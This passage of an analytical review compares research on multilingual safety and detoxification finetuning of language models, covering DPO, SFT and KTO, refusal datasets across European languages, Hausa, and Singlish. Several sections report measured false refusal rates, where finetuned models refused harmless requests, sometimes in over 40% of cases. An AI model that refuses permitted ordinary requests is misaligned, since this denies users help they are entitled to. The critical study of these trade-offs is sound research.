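Stopping training early would save computing time but might not preserve the model's ability to stay in German or Hindi, because bias fell and language consistency worsened at about the same time. Only ten versions of the model were saved, so there could still be a useful stopping point before the first or second one.

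DPO changed the model more gradually, and the changes continued to the end of training. Perplexity rose slowly. The share of new words fell at first and then recovered, and in the non-English languages it ended higher than it began. DPO would have appeared to reduce diversity if the run had stopped early, so the result depends partly on how long training lasted, at least in this model.

### Training method and training strength

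Supervised finetuning used a learning rate of 3e-4, 30 times the 1e-5 used for DPO. Both used optimisers that rescale each update according to the size of recent gradients, so the learning rates give a reasonable idea of how far each step could move the parameters. The supervised datasets were also mostly larger.

Dataset size probably matters less than the learning rate. If the researchers used all of Panda, one pass with four examples per step would take about 24,600 steps. The first quarter would take 6,150 steps, almost exactly as many as the full run on DetoxDPO. Most of the damage from supervised finetuning had already occurred by then, so the extra data can't explain much of the difference. Training on the preferred answers alone also raised toxicity, even though it used no more examples than DPO.

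But none of these comparisons controls for the difference in learning rate. In the earlier experiment by Li, Yong and Bach, raising the learning rate alone increased perplexity under DPO. Lee and colleagues found that DPO at a low rate barely changed GPT-2's parameters. Every set of parameters kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means an identical direction. Supervised finetuning at the same low rate might also have left a model's German mostly intact.

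The confound weakens some conclusions more than others. The finding that DPO can reduce toxicity across languages does not depend on the comparison with supervised finetuning, and Li, Yong and Bach had already found the same thing. The claim that supervised finetuning fails to reduce toxicity is fairly strong, because training harder in a useful direction should have reduced it. Less aggressive training might have avoided the increase in toxicity, but it isn't clear why it would have produced a large decrease. The claim that supervised finetuning damages language consistency more than DPO is the weakest, because a higher learning rate could cause the extra damage by itself.

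Researchers could settle the matter by training with each method at several learning rates and comparing versions that achieve the same reduction in harm. This would work for stereotypes, but for toxicity they would first need a supervised dataset that reduces toxicity at all.

### Why diversity rose in one study and fell in the other

Neplenbroek and colleagues call it surprising that DPO increased diversity, because Li, Yong and Bach had found a decrease. The two studies even used the same preference pairs. They differ in several other ways:

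| | Li, Yong and Bach | Neplenbroek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Distinct-n | New-word share |
| Prompts | RTP-LX, many of them abusive | Neutral sentences from Tatoeba |
| Longest continuation | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Passes through the data | Up to 20 for the larger models | 1 |
| Models | Mostly without instruction tuning | Mostly instruction-tuned |
| Change in Aya 23 | Fell | Rose |

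The choice of models could explain some of the disagreement. An instruction-tuned model is more likely to repeat a neutral sentence that contains no request, which leaves more room for new words after training. But both studies included Aya 23, and its diversity rose in one and fell in the other, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation.

The two studies' results for Aya 23 most likely differ because the studies use different measures. If a model stops copying the prompt and repeats its own phrases instead, the new-word share rises and distinct-n falls, so both results would be correct. Aya 23 started with a new-word share of only 22%, so its copying had a lot of room to fall.

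The prompts may also matter. After an abusive prompt, many DPO-trained models write a report that someone said this and the police are investigating. These reports share much of their wording, and they would probably be less common after a prompt like "The door was already open". Longer training might also increase repetition, as the squeezing effect predicts. The gradual rise in new-word share in Llama 3.1 is evidence against this, but that run ended after one pass through the data and used no other measure.

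Calculating both measures on both sets of prompts would distinguish between these explanations and require no further training. Until someone does this, it is too general to say that DPO either increases or reduces diversity. Neither study compares the meanings of several answers to one prompt, the comparison in which English studies found the clearest loss of diversity.

### Whether less harm always has a cost

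Neplenbroek and colleagues write that whenever bias or toxicity mitigation transferred successfully, at least one measure of language generation got worse, regardless of the dataset or type of finetuning. The more cautious claim in their abstract, that transfer "often" comes at the expense of generation ability, fits the results better.

Most of the successful runs also made the model worse in some identifiable way. Panda reduced language consistency, new-word share and question-answering performance. BiasDPO and DetoxDPO both made the Aya models less fluent. Llama 3.1 became less consistent in its output language after DPO on DetoxDPO. Toxicity also fell in Gemma 2 9B, but the researchers identify no decline in quality for that model. They note that the Aya models and Llama 3.1, which had the clearest declines, also had the largest reductions in toxicity. Gemma may have declined less because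 training changed it less, or its decline may have been too small to distinguish from noise.

The rule is also easy to satisfy. The study has four measures of text quality and general ability: fluency, new-word share, language consistency and question answering. If training moved each one up or down at random, at least one would fall 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Almost any change in how much a model copies will also make either fluency or new-word share look worse. A stricter version of the claim would include a prediction of which measure should fall and by how much.

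Some of the side effects also occurred in English, where supervised finetuning reduced the instruction-tuned models' new-word share and question-answering performance, and DPO raised perplexity. Language consistency did not drop in English, so language switching is the clearest case in this study of damage from using English data for other languages. The loss of fluency could come from the preference pairs themselves, in which case translating them into German would not remove it.

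These drawbacks still matter. A user who writes in Hindi and gets an answer in English has a serious problem, even if the model now scores better on toxicity. But a small rise in perplexity combined with less copying might not bother anyone.

### Which languages gained most

French, Portuguese, German and Swedish were among the languages in which English training reduced toxicity most. Toxicity fell less in Dutch, although Dutch is closely related to English and was among the languages with the largest improvements in mGPT. Debiasing transferred poorly to Spanish on CrowS-Pairs.

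Neplenbroek and colleagues attribute weak transfer in Dutch, Maltese and Catalan to a lack of training data. This is plausible for Maltese but less convincing for Dutch, which Cohere deliberately included in both Aya models. Swedish did well even though it is not one of the Aya models' 23 languages.

The researchers looked for a more general pattern by correlating the change in toxicity after DPO with several properties of each language. These included its share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that many developers use for pretraining, and how similarly the model represents equivalent sentences in that language and English. They also tested how many word pieces the language shares with English and how similar the two grammars are. A negative correlation means that languages with more of the property had larger reductions in toxicity.

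| Model | Common Crawl share | Sentence similarity | Shared word pieces | Similar syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | −0.12 | −0.28 | −0.35 | −0.01 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | −0.60 | −0.67 | −0.59 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3.1, base | −0.44 | 0.08 | 0.14 | −0.09 |

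A language's share of Common Crawl is the most consistent predictor of the reduction. The correlation is negative in every model except Aya Expanse, and the researchers report that it is statistically significant for all but the two Aya models. A possible explanation is that Cohere chose training data to cover particular languages, so the amount of text on the web may not reflect what the Aya models were trained on. But each language's share of the Aya Collection, which Cohere used to train them, predicted the reduction no better (−0.10 and 0.08).

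The statistical significance of these correlations is doubtful. With one value for each of nineteen languages, a correlation would have to be about 0.58 or stronger to be significant at the paper's 1% level, and toxicity scores cover fewer languages. Correlations of −0.30 and −0.40 would be much too weak. The paper also treats −0.57 for syntax as not significant. Perhaps the calculation for Common Crawl used several values per language, but those would not be independent. The pattern is still suggestive because it recurs in four related models.

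Sentence similarity mostly failed to predict transfer. It correlated strongly only in the base version of Gemma, where every other property in the table correlated almost as strongly. In Aya Expanse the correlation was in the opposite direction to the one expected. This seems to contradict Li, Yong and Bach, who found strong correlations in mGPT and Llama 2, but the two studies measured similarity differently. Li, Yong and Bach used retrieval accuracy, while Neplenbroek and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between each sentence and its translation. If a model represented every Hindi sentence as 0.9 similar to every English sentence, the average would be high, but the model could not match a sentence with its translation. Retrieval accuracy may therefore still predict transfer in newer models.

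The classifier could also account for part of the correlation with Common Crawl share. Before training, all four models scored higher for toxicity in English than in other languages, with Aya Expanse at 0.677 in English and 0.472 elsewhere. The models may produce more abuse in English, or Perspective API may detect less of the abuse in other languages. If it detects the least in languages with little text on the web, measured toxicity starts lower there and cannot fall as far. Li, Yong and Bach reduced this problem by using the percentage decrease, while Neplenbroek and colleagues report absolute changes.

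These correlations all concern the reduction in harm. The researchers did not test whether Common Crawl share also predicts which languages lose the most fluency or which ones a model stops using. In a language with little web text, training could reduce harm only slightly but do a lot of damage to the output, or it could have little effect on either.

Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend reducing bias and toxicity directly in the language people will use with the model, especially if it is a low-resource language. This is reasonable given uneven transfer, but they trained their models only on English, so their results don't show whether training in another language would reduce harm more or preserve that language better.

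## Experiments that vary the languages of the training data

English-only training may damage a model's German or Slovak, and experiments that added examples in the affected languages had mixed results. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on refusal data in twelve languages gave far fewer harmful answers than when trained on English data alone, and it rarely switched language. An 8-billion-parameter model gained nothing on average from the extra languages, and often answered in English even when the training data included the user's language.

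### Refusal training in twelve European languages

The most detailed comparison is *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, in which Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani introduce a dataset called RefusEU. Each entry contains a harmful request, a preferred answer, which is always a refusal, and a rejected answer, which is meant to comply. Language models wrote all three. The dataset covers twelve languages. The paper calls English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese high-resource. It calls the other six, which are Slavic or Baltic (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian), low-resource, although Polish and Czech have far more text online than a language like Hausa.

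The researchers took versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B whose refusals had been removed and trained them with DPO on four different mixes of data. They tested each model on 1,400 harmful requests per language. Two safety classifiers judged the answers, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed. The same two classifiers had filtered the training data, so the definition of harm was much the same in training and testing.

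The table gives harmful-response rates in per cent, averaged over all twelve languages and over the six Slavic and Baltic ones.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, all | 8B, Slavic and Baltic | 70B, all | 70B, Slavic and Baltic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 59.38 | 58.99 | 67.93 | 68.69 |
| Balanced (all twelve languages) | 34,668 | 3.52 | 5.98 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| High-resource (six languages) | 17,334 | 3.20 | 3.85 | 2.89 | 5.18 |
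| English only | 2,889 | 2.52 | 3.29 | 5.12 | 9.06 |
| No English (eleven languages) | 31,779 | 2.13 | 2.89 | 2.01 | 2.86 |

The paper states that balanced data produced the lowest rates for both models, but in its table, balanced data had the highest average of the four mixes for the 8B model. It had the lowest rate only in the six high-resource languages, at 1.06% compared with 1.76% for English-only data. The 8B averages are close together, and the paper reports one training run per mix, so their order could be partly due to chance.

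For the 70B model, the advantage of balanced data was much larger. After English-only training, the model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests and 13.5% of Slovak ones. Balanced data reduced these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%. Meta's original instruction-tuned model, with its refusals intact, had rates of 7.4% and 2.4%.

However, the balanced mix is twelve times as large as the English one. All the runs made three passes through their data, so the balanced run also had about twelve times as many training steps. In the 70B model, the average harmful-response rate falls steadily as the number of pairs rises, as we would expect if only the amount of data mattered.

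Language coverage also seems to matter. After training on the high-resource mix, the 70B model's rate was 0.59% in the six languages of the mix and 5.18% in the other six. The amount of training was the same for both groups, although the second group was probably already harder for the model. A cleaner test would spread 2,889 pairs over all twelve languages, about 240 in each, and compare the result with English-only training.

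### When the small model refuses in English

The researchers also recorded how often each model answered in the language of the request. The 70B model did so almost every time, whatever the training data. Its lowest score was 86.1%, for Italian after balanced training. The 8B model switched language much more often. The table shows its language consistency in per cent for selected languages. The last row gives averages recalculated from all twelve languages, because some of the paper's printed averages do not match the individual scores.

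| Language of the request | Before training | Balanced | High-resource | English only | No English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 88.1 | 56.9 | 58.1 | 44.6 | 28.6 |
| French | 97.9 | 22.3 | 97.4 | 95.1 | 77.0 |
| Czech | 82.1 | 82.4 | 90.4 | 40.8 | 80.9 |
| Slovak | 73.8 | 62.5 | 56.1 | 23.4 | 66.6 |
| Slovenian | 87.1 | 42.3 | 71.8 | 43.7 | 70.0 |
| Average of twelve | 90.9 | 68.5 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 70.1 |

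After English-only training, scores for replying in the language of the request fell most in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The paper describes these reductions as nearly 40%, but the scores fell by 41 to 50 percentage points. Balanced training, which added the other languages, prevented the loss in Czech and reduced it in Slovak, but made no difference in Slovenian. The French score fell to 22.3% with balanced training, even though the data included French. On average, balanced training preserved the language of the request no better than English-only training did.

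These scores come from harmful requests, so they mostly measure which language the model refuses in. The 8B model might still answer ordinary Slovak questions in Slovak. Refusing in English is less of a problem than answering those questions in English, and some released models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also refuse in English.

The switching is surprising because DPO on same-language pairs should have little effect on which language a model uses. But DPO can make both answers in a German pair less likely and a third text more likely. That text could plausibly be a standard English refusal, so even German pairs could teach a model to refuse in English. The researchers did not test this explanation, but their single-language runs are consistent with it. After training on German alone, the 8B model answered only 17.0% of German requests in German, down from 88.1%. After training on Italian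 alone, it answered 67.9% of them in German.

The German data may also be weaker than the rest. In one pair, someone claiming to be a colonel in the Federal Police demands to know how the model gave false financial advice. The rejected answer thanks the colonel and says such matters need careful handling, which is evasive but hardly dangerous. A researcher who read machine translations of 100 examples per language judged 57 of the rejected German answers dangerous, compared with 93 in English. Pairs in which neither answer is harmful resemble those that caused problems for Razin and colleagues. But only 63 of the rejected French answers were dangerous, and French-only training left French consistency at 95.6%, so the quality of the pairs can't be the whole explanation.

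### Single-language training and transfer

The single-language runs allow a fairer comparison than the four mixes because each language has the same number of training pairs. The next table shows how the 8B model responded to requests in the six Slavic and Baltic languages after training on one of the other six. Both columns are averages calculated from the paper's results for each language.

| Training language | Harmful-response rate (%) | Answers in the language of the request (%) |
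|---|---|---|
| English | 3.3 | 49.1 |
| French | 3.5 | 15.9 |
| German | 7.7 | 13.1 |
| Spanish | 11.8 | 43.8 |
| Italian | 14.5 | 83.1 |
| Portuguese | 16.9 | 76.6 |

Training on Italian or Portuguese did the most to keep the model answering in the language of the request, but it also left the largest share of harmful answers. Training on French did roughly the opposite. The 8B model may therefore seem safer partly because it switches to English, the language in which it probably refuses most reliably. The paper concludes that enforcing language consistency can make smaller models less safe, but a correlation across training runs is only weak support for this, and Lithuanian is a counterexample. When requests were in the other Slavic and Baltic languages, the model trained on Lithuanian answered in the right language only about 7% of the time, yet around 16% of its answers were harmful.

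Training on English also reduced harmful responses in some languages more than training on those languages did. It reduced the harmful-response rate in Latvian to 6.2%, while training on Latvian reduced it to 8.1% and left the rate in English at 35.0%. The researchers report better transfer between related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese, and training on Spanish left a lower rate in Portuguese (1.9%) than training on Portuguese did (4.9%). But Latvian and Lithuanian are also closely related, and training on Latvian left a rate of 18.0% in Lithuanian. The model's proficiency in the training language may matter more than how closely the two languages are related.

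### Fluency and correctness

To test ordinary writing, the researchers prepared 50 harmless prompts per language for rephrasing something, giving an opinion or writing a polite request. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency and for correctness (whether the answer followed the prompt). The table shows the average grades across the Slavic and Baltic languages, recalculated from the individual scores.

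| Training data | 8B fluency | 8B correctness | 70B fluency | 70B correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Balanced | 2.5 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| High-resource | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| English only | 2.5 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| No English | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

Fluency fell only when the training data contained no English. Correctness fell with every language mix in both models. In the 8B model, English-only training reduced correctness the most. In the 70B model, training on balanced data gave the lowest rate of harmful responses but also the largest loss of correctness.

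False refusals could explain why the 70B model wrote more fluently but did the task less well. RefusEU contains no harmless requests, so a model can't learn from it when not to refuse. A polite refusal in good Latvian would get a high grade for fluency and a low one for correctness. The researchers did not measure the false refusal rate, and without it the harmful-response rates are also harder to interpret.

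The grades are weak evidence. The fluency and correctness tables give the 8B starting model the same six grades for the Slavic and Baltic languages, and several other groups of grades also match, which suggests copying errors. The average of 50 whole-number grades must be a multiple of 0.02, but many of the printed averages, such as 4.23, are not, so some grades probably come from fewer than 50 prompts. The paper doesn't check the grader against native speakers, so a difference of a few tenths means little.

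In the high-resource languages, the 8B model's fluency was 4.3 before training. It stayed between 4.2 and 4.3 under the three mixes that included English and dropped to 3.5 under the mix without English. The 70B model's fluency rose under all four mixes. Its correctness in these languages fell from 4.5 to 4.3 with balanced data and rose to 4.7 with English-only data.

Scores on Global-MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, hardly reflected these changes. The 8B model averaged 52.35% before training and 52.36% after English-only training. Its score in Czech fell by 0.2 percentage points, while the share of harmful Czech requests that it answered in Czech halved. Balanced data had the lowest average of the four mixes for both models, but by less than half a percentage point. The paper's claim that multilingual training preserves general performance is therefore fair for multiple-choice knowledge,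 but not for writing.

### Translating the prompt into English and back

The researchers also tried having Llama answer in English to avoid the weaker languages. A separate model, EuroLLM-9B, translated each prompt into English and translated Llama's answer back.

Translation improved the 8B model's fluency and correctness in the Slavic and Baltic languages. It also helped Meta's original instruction-tuned version, so the benefit does not depend on damage from refusal training. Quality fell slightly in the high-resource languages, most for the model trained without English. The 70B model gained little from translation.

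A developer with a small model could use this method to keep English-only safety training and still answer in Slovak. But EuroLLM writes the text the user reads, so the fluency score largely measures EuroLLM's fluency. The paper doesn't compare the pipeline with letting EuroLLM answer the prompt directly. It also tests the pipeline only on harmless prompts, so the results don't show whether the small model would still refuse a harmful request after translation. Every answer also needs two extra steps, each of which can introduce errors.

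### Refusal data with harmless requests included

Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on refusals in 44 languages but added harmless requests to the data. Their method replaces the dangerous words in an English request with placeholders, translates the resulting template, and fills the placeholders with words in the new language. Using innocuous words produces a harmless request worded almost the same as the dangerous one. The researchers also added general instructions, finetuned the models on the combined data, and then applied DPO to pairs of the models' own answers.

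The table shows results for three instruction-tuned models before training, after supervised finetuning and after DPO. The rates are averages over many languages. The last column is the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Harmful-response rate (%) | False refusal rate (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
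| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |

Supervised finetuning made all three models refuse more harmless requests, and DPO reversed much or all of the increase. The measured false refusal rates may be somewhat too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. The models also improved almost as much in languages outside the training data as in the 44 languages they trained on.

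Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the quality of their general instruction data may have caused the substantial loss in mathematics, in which case better data could avoid it. Their main results don't include fluency or language consistency, and they have no English-only run for comparison. The experiment is good evidence that multilingual refusal data can work in small models, but not that it works better than English data or protects writing quality.

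In an earlier Cohere study, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and Ermis (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion about the trade-off. They used harmful prompts that people had written in different languages, and separated harms recognised everywhere from those specific to a culture. They reported less harm across six languages with "minimal degradation in general performance".

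### Detoxification data in other languages

The choice of training language can affect toxicity even more than it affected refusals. Beniwal and colleagues tested 392 combinations of models, training methods, and training and test languages. They trained each model on 300 harmless sentences in one of seven languages and measured how it completed toxic and neutral sentences in all seven.

The table shows the results for Aya Expanse 8B. Toxicity is the average score on a 100-point scale after toxic prompts, and perplexity is the average after neutral ones.

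| Training language | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 35.0 |
| Spanish | 12.6 | 123.0 |
| German | 13.7 | 24.0 |
| Arabic | 20.7 | 29.6 |
| Russian | 22.6 | 35.1 |
| English | 25.0 | 41.1 |
| Chinese | 31.3 | 32.9 |
| Hindi | 32.6 | 35.3 |

In Aya Expanse, Spanish data reduced toxicity the most and more than tripled perplexity. Spanish data also had the largest effect on both measures in Aya 23. German data reduced Aya Expanse's toxicity almost as much, but the model's perplexity fell. Lower toxicity therefore doesn't always come with higher perplexity, at least on this measure.

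Beniwal and colleagues attribute good transfer to a shared script and a large share of the pretraining data. The English result doesn't fit this explanation, because English uses the Latin alphabet but training on it slightly increased toxicity. English training also doubled the model's toxicity after neutral prompts, from 10.5 to 21.0. Differences between the seven sets of sentences could explain the results better than differences between the languages, especially since each set has only 300 sentences.

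The perplexity figures should be read with caution because the researchers calculated them with the finetuned models, not with a separate scorer. Training on Spanish could have changed both the text the model writes and the perplexity it assigns to a given text. The researchers did not measure output diversity or language consistency.

They also trained on all seven languages together and found that this reduced toxicity less than training on a single language and worsened perplexity overall. If a wider range of languages protected a model, training on all seven should have worked best.

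*From One to Many* had already compared translated toxicity data with original data in 2024. The study used mGPT, the model in which Li, Yong and Bach later found shared toxicity neurons. It tested two methods that leave mGPT unchanged but, during generation, raise the scores of tokens that fit harmless text and lower the scores of tokens that fit toxic text. DExperts does this with two helper models, one finetuned on toxic comments and one on harmless comments. Goodtriever does it by looking up similar passages in collections of toxic and harmless comments.

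Across six high-resource languages, translated English comments reduced toxicity slightly more than comments written in each language. Goodtriever reduced expected maximum toxicity by 44% with translations and 38% with original comments, while DExperts reduced it by 32% and 28%, respectively. This is surprising because translation usually made the comments less toxic, according to Perspective API. The researchers suspect that the classifier favoured translations because much of its multilingual training data came from English.

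Varying the comments across languages also helped DExperts. At first, every language had translations of the same English comments, and DExperts reduced toxicity by only 12% in Arabic, Hindi and Korean. When each language had translations of different comments, the reduction was 43%. A finetuned model can apply what it learns from a Russian comment to Korean, so translating the same 13,000 comments into every language loses some of the benefit of adding languages. Goodtriever, which doesn't finetune anything, did better with the same comments in every language.

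The study measured perplexity and distinct-n mainly to choose settings at which the two methods produced text of similar quality. It reports how these metrics changed with the amount of training data for Portuguese only. It also computed perplexity with mGPT, the same model that generated the text. The comparison therefore supports using translated data to reduce toxicity, but doesn't show whether the resulting text is as fluent as text from a model given original comments.

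## Studies of Hausa, Singlish and Norwegian

Researchers who study a single language can read a model's answers themselves or pay native speakers to do so. They can then find specific problems, such as those in a model's Latvian, that a fluency score averaged over six Slavic and Baltic languages doesn't show. In Hausa, reading the answers showed that one model had a perfect safety score because it could barely write the language. In Norwegian, native speakers preferred the writing of a model trained on its own answers to that of a model trained on translations.

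In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers finetuned several models for Greek, and the first scores suggested that gpt-oss had become worse. But a faulty program had put a stray marker in front of correct answers, and the judge model had marked them wrong because of it. After the researchers fixed the program, the scores showed that gpt-oss had improved. They also counted how often the models switched language, which accuracy scores don't measure. On Greek questions, the original Qwen model switched 16.4 times per 100 sentences and the original gpt-oss 9.7 times, while the finetuned versions never did.

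A text can also be grammatical and in the right language but still sound foreign. In *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, Kunz (2026) tested this in Swedish with pairs of nearly identical sentences. In some pairs only one sentence is acceptable, and in others only one is idiomatic. As the title indicates, models slowly learn to prefer the idiomatic version and quickly lose that preference.

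### A perfect refusal rate in Hausa

Lemofouet and colleagues trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, one of the most widely spoken languages in West Africa. Their data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English dataset of prompts with two answers each. They left out categories they considered less relevant to Hausa speakers, such as copyright, and translated 10,000 examples with Google Translate.

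Human editors then corrected 3,000 of the translations. They repaired the grammar, adjusted the level of formality, and replaced Western organisations and situations with local ones. They also had to restore some of the harmful content in answers that machine translation had softened.

The researchers ran supervised finetuning (SFT) on the 3,000 corrected examples and, separately, on all 10,000. They say each DPO run started from the corresponding SFT model. They tested the models on 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, with Google's Gemini as the only judge. The quality scores in the table are the share of answers rated high plus half the share rated medium, so the best possible score is 1. Helpfulness is calculated the same way from answers rated helpful and partly helpful.

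| Version | Refusal rate (%) | False refusal rate (%) | Helpfulness | Quality, harmful prompts | Quality, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 100 | 9.6 | 0.256 | 0.021 | 0.165 |
| SFT, corrected data | 100 | 40.5 | 0.180 | 0.238 | 0.203 |
| SFT then DPO, corrected data | 100 | 11.0 | 0.255 | 0.023 | 0.143 |
| SFT, all data | 100 | 24.5 | 0.260 | 0.350 | 0.268 |
| SFT then DPO, all data | 100 | 11.0 | 0.235 | 0.036 | 0.133 |

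The refusal rate is misleading because it counts every answer that the judge considered safe. When asked how to steal candles from Bath and Body Works, an American chain of shops, the untuned model gave a muddled description of the shop but did not refuse. The answer is safe only in that it would not help anyone steal candles. Gemini rated 96.2% of the untuned model's answers to harmful prompts as low quality.

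Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the model's apparent safety mostly reflects its weak Hausa. Its harmful-response rate of zero therefore does not predict how safe it would be if it wrote better Hausa. If a developer improved the model's Hausa without changing its safety training, the rate could rise because the model could now write instructions that someone could follow.

### What supervised finetuning improved

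SFT on all the data raised the quality of answers to harmful prompts from 0.021 to 0.350. SFT on the corrected examples alone raised it only to 0.238, so the uncorrected machine translations helped. But the best version was still far from fluent, with Gemini rating only 45% of its answers to harmful prompts as medium or high quality.

The model also began to refuse harmless requests, as we would expect after training on harmful prompts paired with safe answers. False refusals were more common after training on only the corrected examples (40.5%) than on all the examples (24.5%), and the reason for this is less clear. The editors checked that each preferred answer in the corrected examples was a proper refusal, but nobody checked the other 7,000 answers. Some of those may be harmless advice, which would teach the model that it doesn't always have to decline.

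Gemini's ratings of individual answers seem unreliable. In one harmless prompt, the user asks what *dahu* is, and the reference answer is a Hausa food made from millet. The model trained on all the data replied that it was an organisation responsible for looking after animals, and Gemini rated this answer helpful and of high quality. It also gave a high quality rating to a refusal of the candle request that begins well and then tells the user to avoid "something good". Gemini seems to have rated answers in confident Hausa highly whether or not they were correct or made sense.

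The figures for harmless prompts also contain an inconsistency. Gemini could label an answer helpful, partial or refused. If the untuned model refused 9.6% of the prompts, the other 90.4% would each count for at least half a point, so helpfulness would be at least 0.452. The table lists it as 0.256, and its other four rows have the same problem. Perhaps the researchers used a stricter definition of refusal for the false refusal rate, but they don't describe one. A rate of 9.6% is also impossible with exactly 200 prompts, because 19 refusals would be 9.5% and 20 would be 10%. The paper marks the quality scores on harmless prompts as awaiting confirmation for the four trained versions.

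So the improvement in refusals after SFT is large enough to take seriously, but small differences in the other columns are not.

### Whether DPO damaged the Hausa

After DPO, the quality of answers to harmful prompts fell back to 0.023 and 0.036. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model when to refuse but makes it much less fluent, because its loss doesn't reward good writing. This is reasonable in theory, but the scores and text after DPO are suspiciously close to those of the untuned model.

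When asked about *dahu*, the untuned model and both DPO versions repeated the word and then continued in Chinese. Another prompt begins "Idan ka taba zuwa Kano" (if you have ever been to Kano) and asks for the name of the city's king. The same three models began their answers by repeating the question without the word *zuwa*. Neither SFT model did anything similar. In a third example, the paper describes one DPO version's output as nearly identical to the untuned model's.

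We would see these similarities if the SFT stage had not carried over. Lemofouet and colleagues trained adapters, which store the changes separately from the original model. If the DPO run started from the original model by mistake, or if the evaluation loaded only the DPO adapter, the effects of SFT would disappear. The two SFT models also differed considerably in quality and false refusals, yet the DPO versions built on them scored almost the same. The researchers attribute this to the machine-translated pairs, many of which contain two safe answers and so provide little training signal for DPO, but a missing SFT stage would explain it just as well.

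DPO could in principle have undone the SFT, since it can make even preferred answers less likely. But the reference model in this run should have been the SFT model, so it would be odd for training to end up with the same misquotation of a question about Kano.

The paper doesn't rule out a loading error. The researchers could do so by testing the model just before the first DPO training step, when it should score exactly the same as the SFT model. Without that test, the Hausa results aren't good evidence that DPO damages fluency. They also aren't good evidence that DPO reduces false refusals, which fell to 11.0%, because the untuned model rarely refused harmless prompts either.

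### Singlish and training without pairs

Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, mixes in words and grammar from Malay, Chinese languages and Tamil. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model less toxic in Singlish. They used SEA-Lion-v2.1-Instruct, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted for South-East Asia, and compared SFT, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO).

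KTO needs only single answers labelled good or bad, which is convenient for Singlish because preference pairs are hard to collect. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, the gain or loss is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began:

r = ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

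With equal weight on good and bad answers, the losses are:

loss for a good answer = 1 − σ(β × (r − d))

loss for a bad answer = 1 − σ(β × (d − r))

Here d is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. A good answer's gain counts only if it exceeds d.

KTO can distinguish two outcomes that are equivalent under DPO. In the invented DPO example with β = 0.1, the preferred answer became less likely in outcome A and more likely in outcome B. The next table applies KTO to the same changes, treating the preferred answer as good and the rejected one as bad, and setting d to 0 for simplicity.

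| | Change in preferred answer | Change in rejected answer | DPO loss | Total KTO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| Outcome A | −6 | −28 | 0.105 | 0.70 |
| Outcome B | +2 | −20 | 0.105 | 0.57 |

KTO favours outcome B because it scores each answer separately. A model trained with it can't fully compensate for making the good answer less likely by making the bad one even less likely. KTO might therefore protect fluency better than DPO if the good answers are fluent.

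However, the term d can make training push less hard against a bad answer even when the answer's probability has not changed. For example, if the model drifts until d reaches 10, the loss for that answer falls from 0.50 to 0.27. Lim and colleagues introduced a variant, KTO-S, which changes the KL regularisation to make training more stable.

They found that SFT followed by KTO worked better than DPO and needed fewer examples. In their literature review, Lemofouet and colleagues report a 99% reduction in toxicity, but they don't give the rates before and after training, so the figure is hard to assess.

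Lim and colleagues also measured refusals, false refusals and performance on general benchmarks, but not the fluency of the model's Singlish. This omission matters more for Singlish than it would for German. A model that answered every Singlish prompt in polite standard English could do well on toxicity and on English benchmarks. The usual language check would probably not detect the change, since a language identifier may label both as English. Perplexity scores could improve, because most scoring models were trained on far more standard English than Singlish. So we don't know whether this training made the model's Singlish less toxic or just made the model write less Singlish.

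### Training a Norwegian model on its own answers

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, studied fluency much more closely, but they wanted to make a model helpful rather than less harmful. They worked in Norwegian Bokmål, the more common of the two written forms of Norwegian. Safety was one of five criteria in their reward, along with correctness, style, reasoning and conciseness, and they didn't test it separately.

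The Norwegian study started from NorMistral 11B, a version of Mistral Nemo 12B with further pretraining on Norwegian. The model could write Norwegian well but had not learned to answer questions. A short round of SFT on 1,000 English conversations taught it the conversation format. After that, it trained only on its own answers (on-policy training).

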